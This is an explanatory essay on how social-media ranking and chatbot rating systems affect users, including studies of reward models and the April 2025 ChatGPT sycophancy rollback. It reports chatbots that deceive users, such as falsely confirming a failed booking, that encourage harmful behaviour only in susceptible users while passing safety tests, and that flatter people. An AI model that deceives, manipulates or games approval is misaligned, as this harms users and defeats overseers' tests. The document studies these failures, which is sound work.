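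None of this shows that a badly harmed minority exists on any particular platform. Researchers who search through enough subgroups will by chance find one that looks harmed, so they need to name the group beforehand and test it again with new people. Young women on Instagram are the obvious group to test. Several platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that countries, age groups, and heavy and light users often respond very differently to ranking changes, while others thought most changes had fairly similar proportional effects on everyone.

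### What happens when everyone's feed changes

Experiments on individuals also leave out the effects people have on one another. Write W(mine, others') for a person's well-being, which depends on that person's own feed and on the feeds everybody else has. The effect of changing the whole platform from an old ranking to a new one is:

W(new, new) − W(old, old) = [W(new, new) − W(old, new)] + [W(old, new) − W(old, old)]

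Facebook's 2018 comparison with a holdout group measured only the first bracket. The second bracket includes any angrier posts that publishers and political parties wrote in response to the new ranking. The comparison would have shown no difference even if those posts had made everyone less happy.

The second bracket can also be positive. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarization more if a platform used them for everyone, because less hostile people share less hostile posts and writers would adapt to what ranks well. That is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it, and writers might also learn to imitate the signs of compassion that raise a post's rank.

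Measuring the second bracket requires comparing whole communities. Facebook's early growth made this possible, because the site reached American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005. Allcott and colleagues report that Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health. Facebook had no news feed then, so modern ranking can't have been the cause, and today's platform may have quite different effects.

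Between 2008 and 2022, psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations. In the 2020 experiment, leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of people in that age group by about 17% of that amount. As Allcott and colleagues point out, this does not mean that Instagram caused 17% of the national decline. Spending five extra weeks off the app while friends stay on it is very different from a generation growing up with it. Instagram's true share of the decline could be much larger or zero.

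### What the companies' own research found

Companies can survey their users at a scale that outsiders can't easily match. Meta's continuing survey on Facebook and Instagram, TRIPS ("tracking reach of integrity problems survey"), asked people whether they had experienced things like bullying, nudity, misinformation or impersonation in the past seven days. In a 2020 experiment, recent changes to Instagram had made the bullying users reported less severe, but no less common. An automatic filter that counts abusive comments could miss this change, because whether a remark hurts depends partly on who wrote it and what else is happening in the reader's life.

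Such surveys are good evidence of how common an experience is, but weaker evidence of its cause unless the company also has a comparison group. One of the best-known findings comes from Instagram's research with teenagers, which Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2021. In that research, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. They may well have been right, but they couldn't know how they would have felt without the app. The figure also covers only girls who already felt bad about their bodies.

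A document from Massachusetts's lawsuit against Meta gives figures for Instagram's option to hide like counts. Only 0.72% of users hid the counts when they had to turn the option on themselves, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. According to other documents in the case, young users rarely changed their settings and found it "overwhelming" to adjust their notifications. A company can therefore truthfully say that a protective setting is available to everyone, even when almost no one is protected by it.

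Journalists and lawyers choose leaked and court-released documents that support a story or a case, so these documents are not a random sample of a company's research. The company may hold other studies with reassuring results. The documents are more useful for showing what staff knew and when than for estimating the total amount of harm.

### The 2026 trials

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. It awarded $6 million in damages. Meta and YouTube asked for a new trial or a judgment in their favour despite the verdict, and the judge refused in June, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Both companies appealed, according to 630 KHOW's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

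The trial was a bellwether, one of a few cases that courts hear early to help both sides judge how similar ones might go. The jury had to decide whether the companies were more likely than not responsible for harm to this woman. That is a narrower question than researchers ask, and "more likely than not" is a lower standard of proof than most scientists would want for a general claim about cause. A jury can hear about one person's childhood, medical history and app use in far more detail than any large study collects. But it can't observe how that person would have fared without the app, and its verdict doesn't show how many other people the design has harmed.

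The small average effect in the experiments also does not show that the jury was wrong, because a design can seriously harm one person while having little effect on most others. An appeal court could overturn the verdict on legal grounds, such as an error in the judge's instructions, without ruling on the design's psychological effects.

A larger case opened in federal court in Oakland, California, in August. Lawyers for more than two dozen states told the jury that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to young people's mental health and put profit ahead of safety. Meta defended its safety practices as best-in-class, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*. The two sides settled in the trial's second week, before the jury reached a verdict. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to resolve claims by 47 states, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark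 trial*. The judge approved the deal with the 29 states in her court, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The payment does not measure harm, because companies settle for many reasons, including the risk of a larger award.

The settlement also requires Meta to change its products for children by putting a "hard cap" on daily use, adding pauses and stopping push notifications during school hours. Meta must also check users' ages more reliably, restrict material about eating disorders and self-harm, and limit features that encourage social comparison, such as like counts. The evidence for these measures is uneven. Adults who chose their own limits used their apps 16% less, but nobody knows whether children who reach a cap on Instagram will put down their phones or switch to another app such as TikTok. Hiding like counts had almost no measurable benefit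 in Instagram's own test. If the changes reach children in some places earlier than in others, researchers could compare whole groups of friends and learn more than they could from an experiment on separate individuals.

### Rules on addictive design

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks from their services, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In the US, a 2019 Senate bill would have banned infinite scroll and autoplay and set a default limit of 30 minutes a day on social media, but it did not become law. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents, and both also limit notifications at certain hours. They define an addictive feed mainly by whether it uses information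 about the user to select or order posts. A feed that ranks videos by whether a teenager is likely to find them worthwhile can therefore face the same restrictions as one that ranks them by clicks.

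## How do thumbs-up ratings teach a chatbot to flatter?

Chatbot developers collect ratings from paid annotators and from users. The annotators read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, usually following written guidelines. Users can rate answers to their own questions with a thumb, a heart or stars, but most never do. For example, most users of Meta's chatbot never give a heart. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chai, an app for talking to invented characters, asked for a star rating on 5% of its messages, and that 84% of the ratings it received were the maximum of four stars.

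The answers people choose to rate aren't typical. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often left one to close a conversation. Some researchers don't use rating buttons. *WildReward* (2026) turns the user's next message into a score from 1 to 5. A follow-up question counts as positive only if it shows some enthusiasm, so a user who continues working without expressing any tends to count as neutral.

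### From a rating to a score

The second model that a company trains to predict people's reactions is called a reward model. For a thumbs-up, it gives each answer a number u and converts it to a probability:

P(thumbs-up) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty. If P is the predicted probability of a thumbs-up, the penalty is −ln P for an answer that got one and −ln(1 − P) for an answer that didn't. For a prediction of 90%, the penalty is 0.11 if the answer got a thumbs-up and 2.30 if it didn't. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes tuning chatbots in public use, applies this method to most of its user signals.

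For choices between two answers, the usual method is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, and assumes that:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The penalty for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the answer the annotator chose. If annotators choose a flattering answer over a candid one 60% of the time, the best-fitting score for the flattering answer is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Accuracy, charm and agreement all contribute to the same score, which doesn't show which of them led annotators to choose an answer.

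The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealized version of this step. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) After training, the probability of each answer is proportional to:

Probability before training × e^(β × score)

β measures how strongly training favors answers that get higher ratings. Suppose the chatbot flatters 20% of the time before training, and raters prefer flattery by 60% to 40%.

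| Training strength, β | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

A mild preference among raters can thus make a chatbot flatter users often. The result also depends on how often the chatbot flattered to begin with. If it did so only 0.1% of the time, it would still do so less than 1% of the time at β = 5.

A reward model can score flattering answers below candid ones on average and still train a chatbot to flatter more. Suppose one flattering answer in ten is crude, and raters prefer it to a candid answer only 1% of the time, while the other nine are subtle and win 60% of the time. The average flattering answer then scores about 0.1 below a candid one. But training at β = 5 would still raise flattery from 20% to 63% of answers, nearly all of it subtle, because strong training shifts the chatbot towards the highest-scoring answers.

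Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers had a chatbot write more answers and kept the highest-scoring one, flattery rose on those questions and fell on the others. A chatbot trained on such scores would therefore correct users more often on most questions but agree with their mistakes more often on a large minority.

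### How much weight approval gets

Predicted approval is normally one score among several. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the company's main reward and 0.4 on predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a share w of the total weight, the combined scores are:

Candid = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w

Flattering = 0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

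| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 35% | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 37.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The flattering answer wins once approval has more than 37.5% of the weight. Raising that weight from 35% to 40% reverses the result, even though the answers and everyone's opinion of them stay the same.

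The tipping point is the candid answer's lead on the main reward divided by the sum of that lead and the flattering answer's lead on approval. Here it is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%. If the main reward barely favored the candid answer, by 0.05, a weight of about 9% on approval would be enough for flattery to win. A reward model can usually tell good answers from bad ones more easily in arithmetic than in comments on a poem or a marriage. So as a company raises the weight on approval, flattery will probably appear first in personal advice, and tests of mathematics and coding could miss it.

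### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of annotators' choices. They had a language model compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used those features to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

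In another test, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and compared corrections with persuasive answers that endorsed the mistake. The reward model behind Claude 2, a chatbot that Anthropic released in 2023, scored the endorsement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human raters usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. The researchers had picked each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts, so these figures show how vulnerable a reward model can be to persuasive writing, but not how often it favors mistakes in ordinary use.

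Agreeing with someone who is right isn't flattery. A later paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), separates the two by using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one. The last column covers claims about morality or relationships that the model judged invalid.

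| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The general preference for agreement is modest, and much of it comes from cases where agreement is reasonable. This weakens the claim that people reward flattery whenever they see it. But the preference for agreement with invalid moral claims was largest in Chatbot Arena, where voting on answers is quite similar to giving a thumbs-up. The preference for agreement there was also about twice as large when the stakes were high.

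Shapira and colleagues conjectured that raters favour agreement more when they also wrote the prompt, because they may choose the answer that matches their own belief. Every thumbs-up comes from someone who wrote the prompt. The Chatbot Arena result fits the conjecture, but the three collections also differ in their prompts and instructions, and nobody has tested the idea by having different people rate the same answers.

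*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against blaming ratings. It measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models, using three tests. After training on example answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be after the next stage, training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Sharma and colleagues had also noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

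These results make it hard to argue that ratings are the main source of flattery in every chatbot. However, many of the example answers were generated by larger commercial models that had gone through preference training, so some of the flattery may have started with ratings and passed from one model to the next. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this. None of their three models was trained on thumbs-up data from a live product, either.

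An automated judge can have a similar effect without any human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from a language model told to value qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. The trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained on scores from a judge told to play down those qualities. The researchers had looked for values likely to cause this. When they chose values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

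### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a chatbot is trained only to win users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. In each round, the chatbot held conversations, and the researchers trained it on the ones with especially good or bad ratings. They repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

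They used four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared in all of them within a few rounds:

- In therapy-style conversations, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, the chatbot told users that the booking had gone through. They couldn't see the error, so they rated the answer well.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, the chatbot left out the risks. In this simulation, users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards.
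- On political questions, it agreed strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold, however extreme.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that they gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour. The rest gave good ratings for sound advice. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate answers.

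Ratings from the 2% can still shape how the chatbot answers them, because it reads the conversation first and can write differently for different people. Sound advice earns the best ratings from the majority and encouragement earns them from the 2%, so the chatbot gets the highest total by treating the two groups differently. A personalized feed can likewise find the few viewers who like flat-Earth videos. The initial descriptions of susceptible users included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without those hints.

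The safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful therapy answers, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but none of the four versions of this filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, which is harder for a filter to detect. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

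Ordinary tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after the harmful training, and none in the version with 2% susceptible users. A test that doesn't include anyone like those users won't trigger the behaviour. The study shows that even a small number of users who reward harmful advice could be enough to teach a chatbot to give it. It doesn't measure how many real people would reward such advice, because all the users were simulated and the researchers decided how they would rate.

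### Rating the advice after seeing the result

People may rate bad advice highly because they don't yet know how it will turn out. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the user wants to buy something with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see each product's details, but the user can't. If the chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K, the user expects to be happy with it and gives a good rating.

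The researchers trained two versions of Llama-3-8B. For one, a larger language model playing the customer compared conversations immediately after they ended. For the other, the larger model first saw a simulated outcome, such as the customer discovering that the television lacked 8K. The simulation used the product's real details rather than the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gained nothing by raising false hopes.

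Two hundred people then tried the chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. They rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
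| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |

A decision is worth −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. The two chatbots' first ratings are almost identical, so a company comparing the chatbots by thumbs-up would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

This is the clearest demonstration that approval and benefit can differ, but the case favours the method because a single fact settles whether the television was a good purchase, and participants learned it within minutes. To simulate what happens after someone quits a job, a model would have to predict months of that person's life. The method also reduced flattery less than it reduced false claims. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings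 0.700, and the version trained on delayed ratings 0.667.

### What live chatbots learned from their users

The chatbot app Chai used a small reward model, trained on past conversations, to predict how a user would react to an answer. The chatbot wrote four possible answers each time, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score. Irvine and colleagues compared three versions of the reward model with having none, and followed groups of new users for 30 days.

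| The app favoured answers after which the user was likely to | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a replacement answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The prediction that produced the longest conversations had the smallest effect on retention. Avoiding requests for a replacement answer, which are a kind of complaint, brought more people back than keeping them talking did. Star ratings suggested something similar. Predicting whether an answer would get at least two stars lengthened conversations by about 9%, but predicting the full four stars had no clear effect, perhaps because people gave four stars to almost everything. The paper is unfinished in places, with an "X" where some results should be, but the figures for this comparison are complete. Chai treated retention as the goal and didn't measure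 flattery or whether users were better off.

Meta went further and changed the chatbot itself, using predicted hearts at the two weights described earlier, about 9% and 23% of the total.

| Result, compared with no weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" (0.72% without hearts) | 2.0% | 2.8% |

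Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means only about 28 more per 100,000 messages. The same change gave every user a chatbot that scored worse on helpfulness.

The chatbot became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. The version with the heavier weight sometimes answered unclear messages with repeated goodbyes. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart, since people often leave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The reward model linked the heart to the farewell, but the user may have been grateful for the earlier help.

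Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues didn't measure whether the chatbot agreed with false claims more often, so their experiment is better evidence of excessive warmth than of sycophancy in the full sense. But they found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it offered little protection against pleasant but wrong answers.

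By 2026, some developers were using such signals more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that the team tested a range of user signals and kept only two, predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation of the chat. The team used them to select training examples, and said that how to use them effectively in reinforcement learning was still an open question.

### Choosing flattery and writing it

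A feed can only promote flattering posts that somebody has already written, so it can't fill up with praise for one user's unpublished novel. A chatbot can write that praise as soon as the user pastes in a chapter. Feeds can also influence what people write, and political parties reported posting more attacks after Facebook changed its ranking, but they had to notice the change and decide to respond. Training a chatbot directly changes what it writes, and each round of Meta's training took one or two days.

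Chai's system was closer to a feed, since it could only choose among four answers that the chatbot would have written anyway. If 10% of a chatbot's answers are flattering and a flattering answer is always chosen over other answers, the best of four will be flattering 34% of the time. Selection alone can't raise that share further, but if the company trains the chatbot to reproduce the chosen answers and then repeats the process, flattery rises to 34%, then 81%, then more than 99%. Meta also trained repeatedly on the best of four answers. Real training is less extreme than this example because flattering answers aren't always chosen, training also rewards other qualities, and developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

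### What ratings catch

Users notice failures that other tests miss. They know whether the code ran on their computer, whether the recipe worked in their oven, and whether the answer addressed their problem. Annotators working through prepared prompts can't check most of this. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and Meta users who gave more thumbs-downs on their first day were less likely to return.

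Ratings also help predict how users will react to a new model. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot that hadn't trained on predicted hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. The score is therefore useful for spotting changes people will dislike, although Han and colleagues caution that, used alone, it would mainly reward a positive tone.

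Written feedback can be even more useful because it explains what was wrong. If a user writes that the second step divides by zero, the developer can check that. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on real conversations, including users' corrections, and found that they outperformed strong alternatives on reasoning and other tasks.

It is hard to tell from a low rating alone whether an answer was wrong or just unwelcome. Someone who reads the conversation can often tell, but a reward model trained only on the ratings learns to avoid both kinds of answer. Meta's reward model sometimes penalized proper refusals, because users rarely leave a heart when a chatbot declines a request. The team tried to filter such cases out of the training data, with little success, and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

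## What went wrong in the ChatGPT update of April 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people so heavily. Whereas Meta tried its chatbot trained on heart reactions on test groups, OpenAI gave the update to everyone who used ChatGPT, which was about 500 million people each week.

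OpenAI explained the episode twice, first in a short post on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in a much fuller account on 2 May. The main outside source is a New York Times investigation from that November, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for it, some of them anonymously. The company and the newspaper agree on the main events but differ on the cause and on how clear the warnings were.

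### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". *OpenAI undoes its glaze-heavy ChatGPT update* reports that less than ten minutes later, a user complained that ChatGPT sounded like a yes-man. Altman agreed that it "glazes too much" ("glazing" is slang for piling on praise).

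OpenAI's staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they had decided the model was not behaving as they wanted. Altman wrote that day that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025).

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduces both versions, which another user had extracted. The old one included "Try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording, which many readers had suspected, wasn't the cause and that the new prompt was a stopgap. Mikhail Parakhin,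 a former Microsoft executive, said in The Decoder (2025) that once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is part of the model itself and can't simply be switched off with an instruction.

On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. According to Fortune, Altman wrote on Tuesday afternoon that all free users had the older model again and that he hoped paying users would get it later that day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify the restored model as a late March version that staff called GG. That version was one of the updates Altman had just called sycophantic.

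The answers that people posted that weekend were plainly sycophantic. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another described a plan to sell "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. ChatGPT called it genius and suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat (2025). A third claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully", as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

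Some of these users were testing the model. The cereal question was a joke, and VentureBeat mentions someone who pretended to have paranoid delusions. Screenshots also can't show how often the model gave such answers, since people rarely post the sensible ones. But they do show that it could fail on very easy cases.

### Which change caused the flattery?

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI said each had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, the company said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

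Changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful in combination. In the example of the flawed business plan, the flattering answer won once approval had more than 37.5% of the total weight. Suppose the main signal has a weight of 7, and a company adds three new signals that each have a weight of 2 and favour flattery as much as approval did. The candid answer still wins with any one of them added (22% of the total) or any two (36%), but the flattering answer wins with all three (46%). A team that tested the signals one at a time or in pairs would have missed the problem.

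Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation. They report that OpenAI's teams reviewed the update's components on the Monday and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told Reddit users something similar just after the rollback. The two explanations are compatible if user ratings were the largest of several causes.

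The ratings signal may not explain everything, though, because it was new in the April update and Altman had described the previous update as sycophantic too. OpenAI may have used ratings in some other form before, since its first post describes them as a regular part of how it teaches its models. In his commentary on OpenAI's second post, Willison was surprised that the company seemed to be using the data this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years.

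Outsiders have had to guess at the mechanism. Lambert (2025), a researcher who works on this kind of training, suggests in his commentary *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI probably trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the chatbot could too easily score well on it. In his view, a chatbot trained on several rewards at once will always improve on whichever is simplest. Praise is easier to produce than a correct diagnosis of a business plan's flaws.

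The role of memory is even less clear. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Lambert points out that memory features are very hard to test, because the company would have to invent users whose histories cover the whole range of normal use.

The most direct way to find the cause would be to train versions of the update that each leave out one change, and measure how much each version flatters users. OpenAI has not published such a comparison, the weights on its reward signals, or the measures on which each change had looked beneficial. Those measures matter because the launch process included no test for sycophancy, so a change that made answers more flattering would have looked like an improvement if users liked the answers better.

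In July 2025, Georgetown Law listed other gaps in the public record, including what score a model needs for release and who approved this update. More may come out through the courts. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that state investigators have demanded records on ChatGPT's sycophancy and on how the company keeps users engaged.

### What the checks found before release

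OpenAI tested the update, and most of the results were good. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's engineers made many candidate versions of the model and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then tried these on some users, and a version that staff called HH stood out.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
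| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| Test for sycophancy | Nothing, because the launch process had none | No result |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, patterns of use | Favourable |
| Expert testers | Long conversations with the model, to judge how it feels to use | "Felt" slightly off |

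The lack of a sycophancy test is the hardest failure to excuse. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for how its models should behave, includes the instruction "don't be sycophantic". Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. They were also researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but OpenAI had not yet made that work part of its launch process. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy test in 2022. A few hundred prompts describing bad plans would probably have caught answers like the ones users posted.

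The A/B test had a different weakness, because OpenAI judged the model by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had used to train it. A chatbot trained to win approval should get good ratings, so a favourable result mostly confirmed that the training had worked and was poor evidence that the answers had become more useful. Choosing the most popular of several candidate models adds to the problem, because if some flatter users more than others, the choice also favours flattery.

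Users in the test approved of HH and, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were also more likely to come back to it daily. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokeswoman, told the newspaper that the company tracks return visits because a return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". OpenAI withdrew HH within days, even though it had done well on both approval and short-run retention.

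The increase in daily returns doesn't prove that people came back for the flattery. The engineers had also been trying to make GPT-4o better at science and coding and to improve its memory, and Altman thought the recent updates had "some very good parts". To separate these effects, OpenAI would have needed to compare HH with a version that had the same improvements but less praise. It has not published the size of the increase or the length of the test. HH was in general use for only a few days, so nobody can know whether the increase would have lasted. OpenAI suggested that the increase might not have lasted when it wrote that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time".

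Only the expert testers gave a warning, and the two accounts differ on how specific it was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem on Slack but never put it in a formal test report. But if the newspaper's sources are right, people at OpenAI had identified the fault by name before the launch.

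### Why OpenAI released it anyway

The update had good test results, but a few experienced people disliked it. OpenAI said it launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's rules made it likely that the update would launch despite testers' unease. A bad result on a safety evaluation could stop a launch, but those evaluations mostly covered deliberate misuse, which doesn't include undeserved praise for someone asking an honest question. Complaints about personality couldn't formally block a release, so the testers' unease was one consideration among many. OpenAI also expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't plan to announce it in detail.

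Lambert is sympathetic to OpenAI's decision to release the update despite its testers' warning. He estimates that a company checks hundreds of signals before a release, and thinks researchers are trained to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. New models often seem odd in ways that turn out not to matter. If testers object to most updates, a company that held back every update they objected to would release very little. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers raised concerns about earlier versions, so outsiders can't tell how unusual this warning was.

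OpenAI also had a commercial interest in how often people used ChatGPT. In early 2023, it hired a company to measure this. Nick Turley, who later became head of the product, remembered the move as controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure, and Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update.

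Some people in AI concluded that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and retreated only because of the reaction. Lambert disagrees. He had talked to leading staff who train model behaviour at several companies, and reported that they weren't thinking about user retention at all. The later evidence about HH complicates his account but doesn't refute it, because the people who train a model may not be the ones who choose which version to release. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone at OpenAI asked for more flattery, but it could have emerged without a request if the company rewarded thumbs-ups in training and then picked the version that users liked and returned to most.

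### Why users noticed within two days

Part of the problem was that a small test can miss a reaction that becomes obvious after a full release. If one user in 100,000 were annoyed enough by the flattery to post a screenshot, 500 million users would produce 5,000 screenshots. OpenAI says only that its A/B tests involve a small number of users, but a test on 50,000 people would have less than an even chance of including one such person. Even if it did, that person's thumbs-down would barely change the average.

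The A/B test also didn't measure whether the praise was deserved. A user can easily judge whether an answer is pleasant, but needs several answers to find out whether the chatbot is pleasant about everything. The table compares three invented chatbots whose users ask about business plans, half of them good and half bad.

| Chatbot | Good plans it praises | Bad plans it praises | All plans it praises | Chance that a praised plan is good |
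|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Subtle flatterer | 90% | 50% | 70% | 64% |
| Crude flatterer | 95% | 95% | 95% | 50% |

Praise from the candid chatbot is evidence that a plan is good, but a plan praised by the crude flatterer is no more likely to be good than any other. Someone who brings one plan and receives one compliment can't tell which chatbot the compliment came from. If people give a thumbs-up whenever they get praise, the crude flatterer will get nearly twice as many thumbs-ups as the candid chatbot.

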